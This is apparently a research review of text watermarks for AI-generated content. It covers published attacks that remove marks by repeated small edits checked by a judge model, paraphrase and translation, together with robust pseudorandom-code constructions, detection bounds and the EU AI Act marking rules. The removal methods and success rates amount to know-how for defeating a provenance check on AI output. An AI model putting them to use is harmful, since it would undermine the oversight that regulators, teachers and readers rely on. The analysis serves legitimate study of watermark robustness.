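Zhang and colleagues tried the attack in 2023 on news articles of about 200 tokens written by Llama-2-7B. At each step they hid a run of about six words and had T5-XL, a much weaker model, fill the gap. They used a small model trained on human preferences to judge the result, and GPT-3.5 to check it for errors such as repetition and bad grammar. After 200 to 300 steps, they used GPT-4, which played no part in the attack, to compare the final text with the original.

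| Scheme | Average z before | Average z after | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 6.2 | 1.6 | −0.088 |
| Fixed list (Unigram) | 8.2 | 1.5 | −0.081 |
| Random list of Kuditipudi and colleagues | 3.5 | 0.7 | −0.068 |

A score of −0.088 means that GPT-4 strongly preferred the original about 9 percentage points more often than it strongly preferred the edited text. This small score may understate the loss in quality, because slight preferences counted as zero. If the edits had made every text slightly worse, the score would have been 0. The averages also include only the attacks that succeeded. The experimenters could run the detector on intermediate texts and stop once z fell below 1.645, an advantage that the adversary in the proof does not have.

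One of their examples shows both the method and its weakness. A watermarked article about the American football player Hakeem Butler had a z-score of 7.3, which fell to 5.4 after five accepted changes, 4.6 after ten and 2.8 after fifteen. In the original, Butler travels by bus from the middle of Iowa to Indianapolis. After ten changes, he drives there from Iowa City on the I-35, which does not go near Indianapolis, but GPT-4 rated the two versions equally good.

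The experiment did confirm that a weak model can remove the watermark from a stronger model's text. When T5-XL wrote 40 articles by itself, GPT-4 judged all of them much worse than Llama's. Only the combination of small edits and a judge kept the quality near the original. Edelman and colleagues call the attack a proof of concept that "does not work perfectly or very efficiently".

### Traces of the starting text

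In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested whether the assumptions hold in practice. They had Llama-3.1-70B write 270 watermarked stories, essays and news articles of about 500 words each, using the ordinary green list, SIR and the Adaptive Text Watermark (ATW). They then ran the attack with seven editing procedures, which ranged from swapping single words (up to 1,000 times) to rewriting the whole document (100 times).

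To test whether the edits mixed, meaning that the starting text no longer affected the result, the researchers took two answers to the same prompt, ran the attack on one, and asked a language model which answer the edited versions came from. If the edits had mixed, the model could only have guessed. Llama-3.1-70B chose the right answer in 98.8% of the 4,555 tests. GPT-4o resolved all but four of the remaining cases, and the reasoning model o3-mini-high resolved those four. A harder version of the test used 500 sentence paraphrases and very detailed prompts that made the two original answers much alike, but the right one was still identified in all 54 tests.

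This refutes the claim that these procedures mix within a few hundred steps. It matters much less for the watermark, because a watermark can disappear long before every trace of the original text does. In the simplified example, z fell to the 1% threshold while 55% of the words were still original, and anyone could have identified the source. In one of the hardest cases that Harel-Canada and colleagues describe, an essay on space exploration still mentioned NASA's Artemis programme, the year 2024 and helium-3 at the same point in the argument after 108 sentence paraphrases, but a green-list detector does not take such similarities into account.

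Their own figures confirm the difference. Sentence-by-sentence paraphrase removed the green-list mark from 75% of texts, although the origin was identifiable every time. The test is more relevant to a mark carried by the meaning of sentences, since an outline that survives 108 paraphrases may well preserve such a mark. But these editors mostly reworded the existing text, whereas the theorem would also let the adversary change its subject, for example by replacing Artemis with the Hubble telescope.

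### The judges of early 2025

To test the judges, Harel-Canada and colleagues collected 795 human comparisons between a marked text and an edited version of it. People preferred the original in 441 cases, saw no difference in 341 and preferred the edited text in 13. The best automatic judge, a version of GPT-4o trained on part of these comparisons, reached an F1 score of 77% on the rest. Some models at the top of a public ranking of judges did far worse, and one had an F1 of 26%. Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that checking text may not be easier than writing it for language models, since they are trained to produce plausible text and their training data contains few drafts with corrections.

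An F1 score counts both wrong rejections and wrong approvals, but wrong approvals matter much more here because they make the text worse, while wrong rejections only lose the adversary a little time. When the prompt explained that one text was an edited version of the other, 85% of the changes approved by Llama-3.1-70B, which had no extra training, had kept the quality. The figure was 75% for the trained GPT-4o, which had the best F1 score. So the marked model was a fairly good judge of changes to its own text, as Zhang and colleagues had suggested, although it rejected many harmless ones.

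Harel-Canada and colleagues used a faster judge, InternLM, for the attacks themselves. It was correct on only 66% of the changes it approved. It had done better than one alternative in a separate trial with longer attacks, but a more cautious judge might have preserved more of the text's quality.

### Removal rates before and after human review

The attack removed the mark in an average of 26% of cases across the three schemes and seven editing procedures. Harel-Canada and colleagues then had ten volunteers compare up to 20 successful results per combination with the originals, without knowing which was which. The volunteers preferred the original in about 60% of these comparisons. With these judgments taken into account, the average success rate fell to 10%.

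These averages include methods that no sensible adversary would choose, such as swapping single words, which never removed the mark from ATW texts. The next table lists the method that did best against each scheme after human review.

| Scheme | Best procedure | Mark removed | Removed with quality kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | Paraphrasing one sentence at a time | 75% | 49% |
| SIR | Replacing runs of six words | 32% | 23% |
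| ATW | Paraphrasing with DIPPER | 45% | 18% |

(The paper's results table has the labels of the green list and SIR the other way round. The scores show which is which, since SIR averages token scores between −1 and +1 and could not produce the average of 5.3 listed under its name.)

An adversary who knew the best procedure for each scheme would therefore have succeeded about 30% of the time, though with 20 reviews per combination this figure is rough. The best attack on the green list was also fast. Each sentence paraphrase took about a second and each judgment slightly less, so 150 steps took around five minutes. By comparison, a single step with DIPPER took three and a half minutes.

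The removal rates also depend on a strict definition of removal. A mark counted as removed only if the score fell to within two standard deviations of the average for unmarked text, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 2.3%. For the green list, that meant a z of 1.3. All seven procedures brought the average z below 4, the threshold that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used, so a detector with that threshold would have missed many more of the edited texts. An adversary with access to the detector could have stopped the attack at the lowest score along the way, which would have raised the removal rate from 26% to 36%.

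The human review was strict in a different way, because readers rarely judge two equally good texts to be exactly equal. If they never declared a tie, they would prefer the original half the time by chance. Harel-Canada and colleagues did not have the volunteers compare two unedited answers, so it is unclear how much of the 60% reflects real damage.

These results also don't show that a watermark can be robust without harming quality. None of the three schemes is distortion-free. Texts marked with ATW, which resisted removal best, had an average perplexity of 63, compared with 9 for unmarked text, and averaged 16 grammar errors instead of 4. A few badly garbled outputs, one with over 250 errors, account for much of these increases.

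*Sandcastles in the Storm* shows that the attack was slow and often damaged the text when it used the editors and judges of early 2025. This is good evidence against the claim by Zhang and colleagues that their assumptions already held in practice. It does not refute the theorem, which applies only if an adversary has a good enough judge and editor. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge this and add that better judges could make the attack viable.

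### Islands of good text

The proof also assumes that the adversary can get from any good answer to any other without passing through a bad one. Harel-Canada and colleagues doubt this as well. *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* are both excellent answers to a request for a story, but a text halfway between them would probably be a muddle. The good answers may therefore fall into separate groups, with no way to move between them by small edits without producing bad answers. An adversary could get around this by temporarily accepting lower quality or by making larger edits.

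An island protects a watermark only if the key determined which island the model wrote on, because then every text the adversary can reach counts as marked. The model in the earlier example, which tells only a few stories known to the key holder, is marked in this way. An island does not protect a word-level mark, because there are a vast number of ways to word the *Star Wars* story and only a small share of them carry the mark. The adversary can therefore remove the mark without leaving the island.

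Sentence-level schemes are a milder version of the same idea, since the key limits what each sentence may be about. The protection has the drawback already described for watermarks in meaning, which is that everyone who asks the model for a story gets one from the same small selection.

### Stronger judges and editors

The models in these experiments are old, and progress since then affects some of the assumptions more than others. The false-positive rate is a property of the detector, so better models leave it unchanged. Judging should have become easier, although the 77% and 85% figures don't measure current models. Harel-Canada and colleagues named cheap reasoning models as a likely improvement, and in their own tests of origin the one reasoning model resolved the cases that GPT-4o could not. Because people disagree about style, no judge will match human preferences perfectly, but an adversary's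 judge only has to be as demanding as the person who will read the text.

Program code is a harder case. *Disappearing Ink* (2025) objects that a judge would have to check whether a program does exactly what the prompt described, which it calls an open problem and too resource-intensive for a realistic attack. AI agents can now write and run tests, which makes the check less demanding, though passing tests doesn't prove that a program is correct. An adversary can also avoid the problem by using only changes known to preserve a program's behaviour, such as consistently renaming its variables.

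Better editors matter because they allow larger steps. In the 2025 experiments, the judge accepted 80% of single-word changes and 74% of sentence paraphrases, but only 36% to 54% of whole-document rewrites. Larger steps removed more of the original at once but failed more often, and a model that can rewrite a page without spoiling it avoids much of this trade-off. The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* (2026) that even tiny models running on a home computer can now paraphrase well enough. The measurements support this for word-level marks. In the comparison by Gumma and colleagues, a single rewrite by a 27-billion-parameter model, without any judge or repeated steps, left only 11% of green-list and SynthID-Text passages detectable.

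That rewriter was far larger than the models whose text it rewrote. Schäfer and colleagues likewise describe their paraphraser, GPT-4o-mini, as substantially more capable than the marked model. The adversary in these newer tests is stronger than the theorem allows, which makes removal easier, but it also has to preserve the meaning, which the theorem does not require and which makes removal harder. A direct test of the theorem would let a small current model edit a leading model's output, including its content, with a current model as judge.

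Edelman and colleagues expect the balance to keep moving towards the adversary, because more capable models judge and edit text better but do not make watermarks easier to embed. This is probably right for word-level marks. It is less clear for marks in the meaning of sentences. Embedding those depends on the model finding many good candidates for the next sentence, and a more capable model may be better at that too.

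### A prompt with only one right answer

Zhang and colleagues support the same expectation with a thought experiment. Suppose a prompt has N good answers. The adversary adds the condition that a hash of the answer, which is in effect a random number between 1 and 2^256, must be smaller than 2^256/N. Each good answer meets the condition with probability 1/N, so on average one of them does. A model that follows the prompt then has to give that answer and can't choose among several to embed a watermark.

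If N is a million, the chance that exactly one answer qualifies is about 37%, and the chance that none does is about the same. The adversary would therefore try different hashes and find a suitable N by trial and error.

In November 2023, models could not compute even simple hash functions. A model that can run code now does so instantly, but the larger obstacle remains, which is finding an answer whose hash meets the required condition. A 200-token answer with one bit of choice per token has 2^200 versions. With a good hash, the model cannot predict which of them qualifies, so it would have to try them more or less blindly, and no computer could finish that search. The model could feasibly meet a milder condition that one draft in a thousand satisfies, but this uses only 10 of the 200 bits. The watermarking software would also have marked every draft as the model wrote it, including the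 one that qualified.

A simpler hash would make the search easier. If the answer consists of 200 independent choices between two synonyms, and the condition amounts to 200 equations about those choices, a short program could solve them at once. But an adversary with a list of the choices could make each one at random and would not need the hash.

Conditions on the form of a text also tend to damage it. Goedecke asked for an explanation of SynthID in which every fifth letter is an "e". GPT-5.5 could not write one. GPT-5.5-Pro produced 25 words that met the condition, mostly five-letter words such as "trace" and "maybe", and they explained almost nothing. The thought experiment still illustrates well that a demanding prompt leaves less room for a watermark, but it is not yet feasible as an attack.

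### An adversary with an equally good unmarked model

The adversary doesn't need any of this if they have an unmarked model that writes as well as the marked one. They can give that model the same prompt and ignore the marked answer. The detector will flag the result no more often than any other unmarked text, whether the watermark is in the words or in the meaning. Both sides of the dispute accept this. Edelman and colleagues exclude the case by definition, and Harel-Canada and colleagues count an attack as a success only if the adversary's model is much weaker than the marked one.

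Whether an unmarked model does as well as the marked one depends on the task. The student in Barak's example needs a model that can write an A-grade essay, so it doesn't matter if the marked model is far better at mathematics. A watermark can stop people like this student only if no unmarked model they can use is good enough for their purpose.

Some people who want to remove a watermark have an unmarked model that writes fluently but could not have produced the analysis in the marked answer. They need to keep that analysis and change only how it is expressed. The theorem does not guarantee that they can remove the mark under this constraint, and a detector could still find a watermark carried by the meaning.

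## What can be proved about robustness and distortion

The random-walk theorem assumes the adversary can change anything in a text as long as it preserves the quality. The theorems showing that watermarks can be robust restrict the adversary, usually by limiting the share of tokens it may change. Cryptographers have proved that, within such limits, a watermark can survive editing and still be undetectable without the key.

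### Codewords that look random

Error-correcting codes work by adding redundancy. The simplest one sends every bit three times and takes the majority value, but anyone can see the repetition. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) constructs codes whose codewords no efficient test can distinguish from random bits without a key. The key holder can recognise a codeword even after many of its bits have changed.

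The redundancy consists of parity checks, which are small secret sets of positions whose bits add up to an even number. In a random string, each check holds half the time. Suppose each check covers three positions and errors flip 20% of the bits at random. A check then still holds with probability (1 + (1 − 2 × 0.2)³)/2, or about 61%. With 500 checks, about 304 should hold, compared with 250 in a random string. The standard deviation is about 11, so z is about 4.8.

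Checks that use few positions survive errors best, but they are also the easiest for outsiders to find. A codeword of 1,000 bits has 166 million sets of three positions, and a computer can test them all against a collection of codewords. Using ten positions per check would raise the number of sets to about 10²³. But after the same errors, each check would hold only 50.3% of the time, so the detector would need over 400,000 checks to reach a z of 4.

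Christ and Gunn let the size of the checks grow with the logarithm of the codeword's length. They prove that the codewords look random if a well-known problem, learning parity with noise, is hard enough. That problem is to recover a secret string of bits from many sums of randomly chosen bits from it, when some of the sums are wrong.

### From a code to a watermark

To write the mark, the software replaces the random numbers used in sampling with a codeword. For simplicity, suppose that every token is a single bit and that the model gives 1 a probability of 30%. If the next codeword bit is 0, the software writes 0. If it is 1, the software writes 1 with a probability of 60% and otherwise 0. Codeword bits behave like fair coin tosses, so 1 still comes up 30% of the time. The written bit matches the codeword bit 80% of the time. If the model had given 1 a probability of only 1%, the two bits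 would match 51% of the time.

The text is a noisy copy of the codeword. The model's token probabilities cause the first errors, and editing adds more. The detector applies the parity checks directly to the text. The watermark is undetectable because anyone who could tell marked from unmarked output could also tell codewords from random bits.

Each response gets a new codeword, so users don't lose variety. The random-list scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues allows much less variety. Golowich and Moitra (2025) point out in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* that, for a given prompt, the scheme's answer depends only on the starting point in the list. A list of 10,000 numbers therefore allows at most 10,000 answers to that prompt, and users should expect a repeat after roughly 100.

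Given enough text, Christ and Gunn's watermark survives cropping, random substitutions at any constant rate below one half, and random deletions at any constant rate below one. It handles deletions by encoding each codeword bit as a block of random bits whose majority value is that bit, since losing a few bits rarely changes the majority.

The guarantee for deletions requires edits to affect each position independently and the model's preferences to act like independent random errors. Golowich and Moitra object that earlier words strongly influence later ones. The guarantee for substitutions is firmer because, as they note, a small change to the proof extends it to substitutions the adversary chooses.

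An adversary can also learn from other marked answers. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues, 2024) describes a contrived watermark that resists ordinary edits but turns off whenever the prompt contains marked text, so an adversary can remove it by pasting the model's first answer into a second request. The paper proves that a slightly modified version of Christ and Gunn's code does not have this weakness. The modified code tolerates any share of substitutions below one half, even when the adversary choosing them has seen many codewords.

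They also show that every undetectable, robust watermark contains such a code. If a user asks the model for a random sequence of the words "apple" and "orange", its answers look like coin tosses, but the detector still recognises them after errors. Progress on undetectable watermarks therefore requires progress on these codes.

### Insertions and deletions

Inserting one word shifts every later word, so the detector checks the wrong bits. Golowich and Moitra avoid this by making each output symbol, roughly, a number that identifies a position in a hidden codeword. The detector reconstructs the codeword from the numbers that appear, so an insertion or deletion affects only one position. Their watermark is undetectable and survives a constant fraction of insertions, deletions and substitutions, even if an adversary chooses them.

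The addresses require a large vocabulary, which has to grow with the level of security. The text's average entropy also has to be a constant share of the maximum possible. With 50,000 tokens that maximum is 15.6 bits per token, whereas *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) puts the entropy of real text at only about one bit per word. Golowich and Moitra suggest enlarging the vocabulary by merging runs of tokens into larger units, but one changed word then spoils a whole unit.

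Some entropy requirement is unavoidable, because if only a tiny share of the tokens involved any choice, an adversary could erase the mark by overwriting just those tokens.

Christ, Golowich and colleagues use an alphabet of only two symbols. They start from a standard error-correcting code, secretly shuffle the positions, relabel the symbols at each position and add random errors. Their permuted codes conjecture is that the result looks random. The conjecture is false in general if any of these three steps is left out. In its favour, it follows from an earlier conjecture in cryptography, and they prove that a small number of codewords is almost perfectly random. But it is new, and cryptographers have had little time to attack it.

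The new code may also be much harder to break. Earlier codes hid patterns on about log n of a codeword's n positions, so an attacker could find one in roughly n^(log n) steps, far fewer than an exponential search. The new code has no known weakness of this kind. It also tolerates its permitted share of edits, even from an adversary who knows the key and has unlimited computing power. A company could therefore let anyone run the detector without making the mark easier to remove.

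If the text has an average entropy of α per token, the watermark tolerates a share of edits proportional to about α⁷. Halving the entropy cuts the guaranteed share by a factor of about 128. The theorem doesn't specify the constant in front of α⁷, so it doesn't guarantee any particular percentage.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors*, returned to the better-tested assumptions of Christ and Gunn. They use a random procedure that copies a string bit by bit and sometimes copies the same bit again. If two strings differ by k edits, their copies usually differ in at most about k² positions, and a code that tolerates substitutions can handle those differences. The resulting code uses only two symbols and lets a company publish the key for writing codewords. However, it tolerates only n^(1−c) edits in n symbols, for a constant c between 0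 and 1, so the tolerated share shrinks toward zero as n grows. With c = 0.5, and ignoring constants, that is 100 edits in 10,000 symbols and 1,000 edits in a million.

| Work | Edits tolerated | Entropy needed | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christ and Gunn | Random substitutions (under half) and random deletions | A constant amount per token | Learning parity with noise is hard |
| Golowich and Moitra | A constant share, chosen by the adversary | A constant share of the maximum, with a large vocabulary | Simple functions exist that look random |
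| Christ, Golowich and colleagues | A share of about α⁷, chosen by the adversary | Any constant α per token | Permuted codes conjecture |
| Huang and colleagues | A vanishing share, chosen by the adversary | Not stated for text, but the code needs only two symbols | Same as Christ and Gunn |

### Why these theorems don't cover paraphrase

All these guarantees depend on how many symbols change, regardless of the text's meaning. Turning "The committee postponed the vote" into "The panel put off its decision" takes four substitutions and an insertion, which is five edits to a five-word sentence. A translation into German replaces every word. Christ and Gunn's code can handle many substitutions, but only if the remaining symbols keep their positions or drop out at random. A paraphraser replaces whole phrases and shifts everything after them. The later codes can handle such shifts, but only if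 the text has far fewer edits.

Golowich and Moitra accept this limit. They have in mind an editor who is only trying to improve an article, or a student who asks a model for an essay right before the deadline and has little time to disguise it. They note that even an adversary could, with little effort, replace 5% of the words with synonyms, so they require a watermark to survive edits to a constant fraction of the text.

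Better codes can't raise the limit indefinitely. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* proves that with an alphabet of q symbols, no mark survives if the adversary can change more than a share 1 − 1/q of the symbols in the text. If someone replaces every symbol with a random one, a share 1/q stays the same by chance and the rest change. The result is random, so a detector that flagged it would flag random strings in general.

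With two symbols, the threshold is a substitution rate of one half. Above it, allowing more false alarms doesn't help. A detector allowed to flag a share c of random strings catches only about the same share of marked texts, so it does no better than flagging texts at random. Simple constructions work at every rate below the threshold, and in this sense Christ and Gunn's tolerance for substitutions is the best possible.

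In a green-list scheme, an editor has to replace every word, as a translator does, to change half of the bits. Each word carries one bit, its colour, and a replacement has the same colour as the original half the time, so replacing 70% of the words changes only about 35% of the bits.

The theorem doesn't depend on an unproved assumption about what computers can't do, or on an adversary who can judge quality. But it also doesn't account for how the changes affect the content. In the same paper, an ordinary crop and resize flipped about half of the hidden bits in images watermarked with a pseudorandom code. This erased the mark, although the picture looked intact. Flipping half the hidden bits in a text takes much more work.

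Alrabiah and colleagues point out that a code can also be embedded in a representation of the content's meaning, as in that image watermark. If a paraphrase flipped only a few bits of such a representation, a code that tolerates substitutions would be enough. AliMark does something similar by turning each sentence's embedding into eight bits. The limit described earlier on marks in meaning still applies to such schemes.

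### When machine text resembles human text

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) derives a different kind of limit, based on how much two sources of text overlap. It measures overlap by the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to the same set of texts. TV is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

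A detector flags some set of texts, so its detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.2, a detector with 1% false positives finds at most 21% of machine texts. Adding up this limit over all false-positive rates gives a bound on the area under the curve, called AUC in earlier sections and AUROC in the paper:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With TV = 0.2, the bound is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that better models produce text more like human text, which should reduce TV and make detection harder. In their estimates for four sizes of GPT-2, the TV between model output and human web text fell as model size increased.

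Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has more than one text to go on. If all the posts from a social media account come from the same source, small differences add up, and the TV between the collections approaches 1. For a single-text distance of δ, they give the number of independent samples needed for an AUROC of ε, leaving constants aside, as

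n ≈ (1/δ²) · log(1/(1 − ε))

With δ = 0.1, a detector given one sample can reach an AUROC of at most 0.6, and it needs around 300 samples to reach 0.95. In one experiment, giving a simple detector two samples instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Paraphrasing lowered detection by about 15%, but detection still improved with longer texts. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) also concludes that more samples significantly improve the chances of detection.

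Both results are correct, and which one matters depends on how much text is available. A platform may have hundreds of posts from a suspected bot, but a teacher has one essay. Chakraborty and colleagues show that detection needs more sentences when they depend on each other, as sentences within an essay do.

### What the bound means for watermarks

The argument about human-like text does not apply to a good watermark, because its detector has the key as well as the text. Suppose a text contains 200 choices between two synonyms, and people and the unmarked model both pick either word with equal probability. The TV between human and unmarked text is then 0, and no style detector can work. If the marked model uses the key to make these choices, however, the detector finds 200 matches where a human writer would produce about 100, so marked and human texts hardly overlap given the key.

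The bound matters once a paraphraser has weakened the mark. The comparison is then between paraphrased marked text and unmarked text, both scored with the company's key. In the earlier example with 30% of positions intact, the average marked score is 1.3 standard deviations above the average unmarked one. For a detector that only counts green words, this gives a TV of about 0.48. The bound allows an AUROC of up to 0.87 and a detection rate of up to 49% at 1% false positives. Under the bell-curve assumption, the actual values are 0.82 and 15%. Longer text also helps here, and Chakraborty and colleagues' factor of 1/δ² matches the earlier rule for how much text a weakened mark needs.

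Sadasivan and colleagues paraphrased green-list texts of about 300 tokens with DIPPER up to five times, and the detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. To reach rates this low, the adversary had to keep whichever version scored lowest, which required access to the detector. Human raters gave 70% of all the paraphrases at least four out of five for preserving the content. In a separate test of the random-list scheme, paraphrasing with Llama-2-7B cut detection from 99% to 53% after one round and 26% after five.

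### How many meanings a mark needs

Ai and He combine robustness, false alarms and distortion in one formula. They sort all texts into K meanings and let the adversary replace a text with any other text of the same meaning. The false-positive rate may not exceed α for any human text whatsoever. The marked model's output, averaged over the shared randomness, may differ from the unmarked model's by at most ε. If P_k is the probability that the marked model expresses meaning k, the lowest possible share of missed texts is

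β = the minimum of Σ_k max(P_k − α, 0)

over all output distributions that the distortion limit allows.

The formula follows from a short argument. A person might write a text with meaning k, so the detector may flag that meaning under at most a share α of the possible secrets. The probability that the marked model expresses meaning k and the detector flags it is therefore at most the smaller of α and P_k. If P_k is larger than α, the difference goes undetected.

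Suppose a prompt has three possible meanings, which the unmarked model expresses with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is 0.25. Without distortion, the detector misses at least 0.25 + 0.05 + 0, or 30%, of marked texts. If ε allows a shift of 0.05 in probability from the first meaning to the third, this minimum falls to 25%. More distortion cannot lower it further, because each of the three meanings can add at most 0.25 to the detection rate, for a total of 75%.

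At a more realistic false-positive rate of 1%, a detector that responds only to meaning can catch a distortion-free watermark at most K% of the time when there are K equally likely meanings. The limit is 1% for a sentence with one correct translation, which is no better than chance, and 10% for a question with ten equally likely answers. With 100 or more equally likely answers, the limit disappears. An open-ended request can easily have more than 100 good answers, which leaves room in principle for a distortion-free watermark that survives every faithful paraphrase.

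Reaching the limit in practice is harder, because the theorem assumes the detector has the random values behind each text. If a company used the same values every time, everyone who asked the same question would get answers with the same meaning. If it varied the values between responses, the detector would have to work out which ones were used, and trying every possibility would add false alarms with each attempt.

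### From the theorem to PASA

PASA, the scheme that Ai and He built on this theory, applies the idea to individual tokens. An embedding network sorts the vocabulary into K clusters of tokens with related meanings, four by default. The software then chooses each token as follows:

1. It adds up the model's probabilities for the tokens in each cluster.
2. It caps each cluster's total at α and assigns the excess to an extra outcome called overflow.
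3. It seeds a random number generator with the key and the clusters of the last few tokens, and draws a cluster or overflow with the capped probabilities.
4. If it has drawn a cluster, it picks a token from that cluster in the model's own proportions. If it has drawn overflow, it picks from the excess.

With α = 0.25 and the example's three cluster probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the draw picks the clusters with probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2, and overflow with probability 0.3. Overflow adds 0.25 to the first cluster and 0.05 to the second, which restores the original probabilities. The detector repeats the draw for each token and counts how often the token's cluster matches the result. They match for 70% of marked tokens and 24% of unmarked ones with the same cluster probabilities. To repeat the draw, the detector needs the model's probabilities, which it estimates with a smaller model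 of the same family.

Ai and He tested PASA on news text from Llama-2-13B. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate after DIPPER paraphrased the texts with its wording setting at 60.

| Scheme | No reordering | Reordering at 20 | Reordering at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASA | 59% | 57% | 54% |
| Green list | 48% | 36% | 31% |
| Random list of Kuditipudi and colleagues | 41% | 30% | 12% |

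PASA's lead grew as the paraphraser reordered more of the text. When the model T5-XXL replaced words without reordering them, the random list did better, with 87% detection against 80% for PASA. PASA's perplexity was 11.4, compared with 12.4 for unmarked text, and generation took only 3% longer. PASA still missed 40% or more of watermarked texts after DIPPER paraphrased them, and Ai and He expect worse results under very strong rewriting.

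The theorem doesn't guarantee even these results, because it concerns the meanings of whole texts, while PASA uses clusters of tokens. With four clusters, each holds thousands of tokens, many of them unrelated. Replacing "committee" with "panel" often leaves the token in the same cluster, but replacing one word with three shifts the rest of the sequence.

With four clusters and a window of three tokens, PASA has only 64 possible seeds. A long response has to reuse them, as it does SimKey's 64 keys, so PASA is not distortion-free over a whole response. Ai and He acknowledge that a small window may make text less coherent, but a larger window made the watermark fragile. When T5 replaced half the tokens, widening the window from three tokens to eight cut detection from 72% to 15%. The watermark remained robust with 3 to 100 clusters, but robustness fell quickly above 500.

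### Does better shared randomness help?

The writer and the detector of a watermark share only the key and the random values derived from it. In *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a designer could detect more texts by choosing the distribution of these values to suit the model. Their limit is the same formula with exact texts in place of meanings, and choosing the distribution does not change it.

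In one of their examples, the model writes a, b or c with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and α is 1/4. The shared value is a random number between 0 and 1. The designer assigns the interval from 0 to 1/4 to a, from 1/4 to 1/2 to b, and from 1/2 to 2/3 to c. If the number falls in one of these intervals, the model writes the corresponding letter and the detector flags it. If the number falls in the last third, the model writes a or b to supply their missing probabilities of 1/4 and 1/12, and the detector flags nothing. The detector therefore misses a third of marked texts, which is exactly the limit of 1/4 + 1/12.

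This detector must know the model's probabilities to set the intervals. If the designer can choose the distribution of the shared values, a fixed rule that works for every model reaches the same limit. A fixed rule with uniform random values does worse. For example, if the shared value is one of twelve equally likely symbols and the detector flags a letter only when it equals the symbol, each letter can contribute at most 1/12 to the detection rate, and the detector misses 75% of marked texts instead of 33%. With four symbols, each would have a probability of exactly α, and the scheme would reach the limit again.

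These results show what is possible for whole texts, but they don't give a practical way to generate such texts token by token. They also assume that nobody edits the text, and He, Liu and colleagues leave paraphrase to future work.

A mark that carries a message needs much more freedom of choice than a yes-or-no mark. *Fundamental Trade-Offs in Multi-Bit Watermarking of Stochastic Processes* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with m possible messages, α/m replaces α in the formula, because the messages share the allowed false-positive rate. The same substitution in Ai and He's formula gives the requirement for a mark that survives every faithful paraphrase. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a yes-or-no mark needs at least 100 equally likely meanings to catch every text, or about 7 bits of entropy in what the answer says. A 32-bit message needs about 430 billion meanings, or 39 bits.

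## What AI oversight can rest on text watermarks

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark the text their systems produce so that software can detect it, although researchers still disagree about how robust a mark can be. It therefore matters what a teacher, a regulator or another AI company can conclude from marks that paraphrase and translation weaken.

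### The EU rules

Article 50(2) of the Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may take into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define a provider as, roughly, anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU under their own name. The duty can apply to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output. It does not apply to systems that only help with standard editing, or that do not substantially change the user's material or its meaning. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum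 fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

The details are in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which appeared on 10 June. Signing it is voluntary. The European Commission has accepted it as adequate, so signatories can rely on its measures, while other companies have to convince national authorities that their own methods are good enough. These are its main provisions for text:

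- Free-form text, such as a chat reply, needs a watermark unless it is shorter than 200 tokens. Text in a file that can hold metadata, such as a PDF, generally needs signed metadata as well.
- Marking and detection should withstand ordinary changes, including synonyms, "paraphrasing" and "translation cycles", as well as deliberate attacks, as far as this is technically feasible.
- Companies must offer a free detector. They may restrict the one for free-form text to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, until the technology becomes more reliable.
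- Companies may also log their models' output, but logs alone are not enough.
- By 2 February 2027, companies must make their detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a public signal in the text that identifies the right detector.

The EU's AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission.

### Requirements without a pass mark

The Code sets no minimum detection rate, and companies test their watermarks against internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. It is therefore hard to say whether any current text watermark is robust enough. Regulators can ask to see the companies' documentation.

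Anthropic, which signed the Code, warns that Claude's text may carry no detectable mark after heavy editing, paraphrase or translation. OpenAI's detector misses about a fifth of unedited psychology passages at 200 tokens, the length at which the duty to watermark begins, and it misses most passages once a quarter of the words have changed. Neither company is necessarily breaking the rules, because the law requires only what is feasible. The Code's list of examples includes "translation cycles", which most naturally means translating a text into another language and back, the mildest of the three routes described earlier. One-way translation is not on the list, although the list is open-ended.

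Because the rules refer to the state of the art, they could become stricter over time. Some sentence-level marks survived whole-document paraphrase far better than SynthID-Text did, so a regulator could ask why no company uses one. A company could reply that these schemes draw dozens of candidates for every sentence, that most tests used small models, and that several schemes make the text more repetitive. That answer is reasonable today, but it would be much weaker if someone showed that a version needing little compute worked on a leading model. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega et al., 2026) also finds several points where policy and technical capability do not match.

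### Who marks text and who can check it

The three best-known companies have made different choices:

| Company | Text that carries a mark | Who can test a text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output of supported Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations, including regulators, media, researchers and educational organisations, and some business customers |
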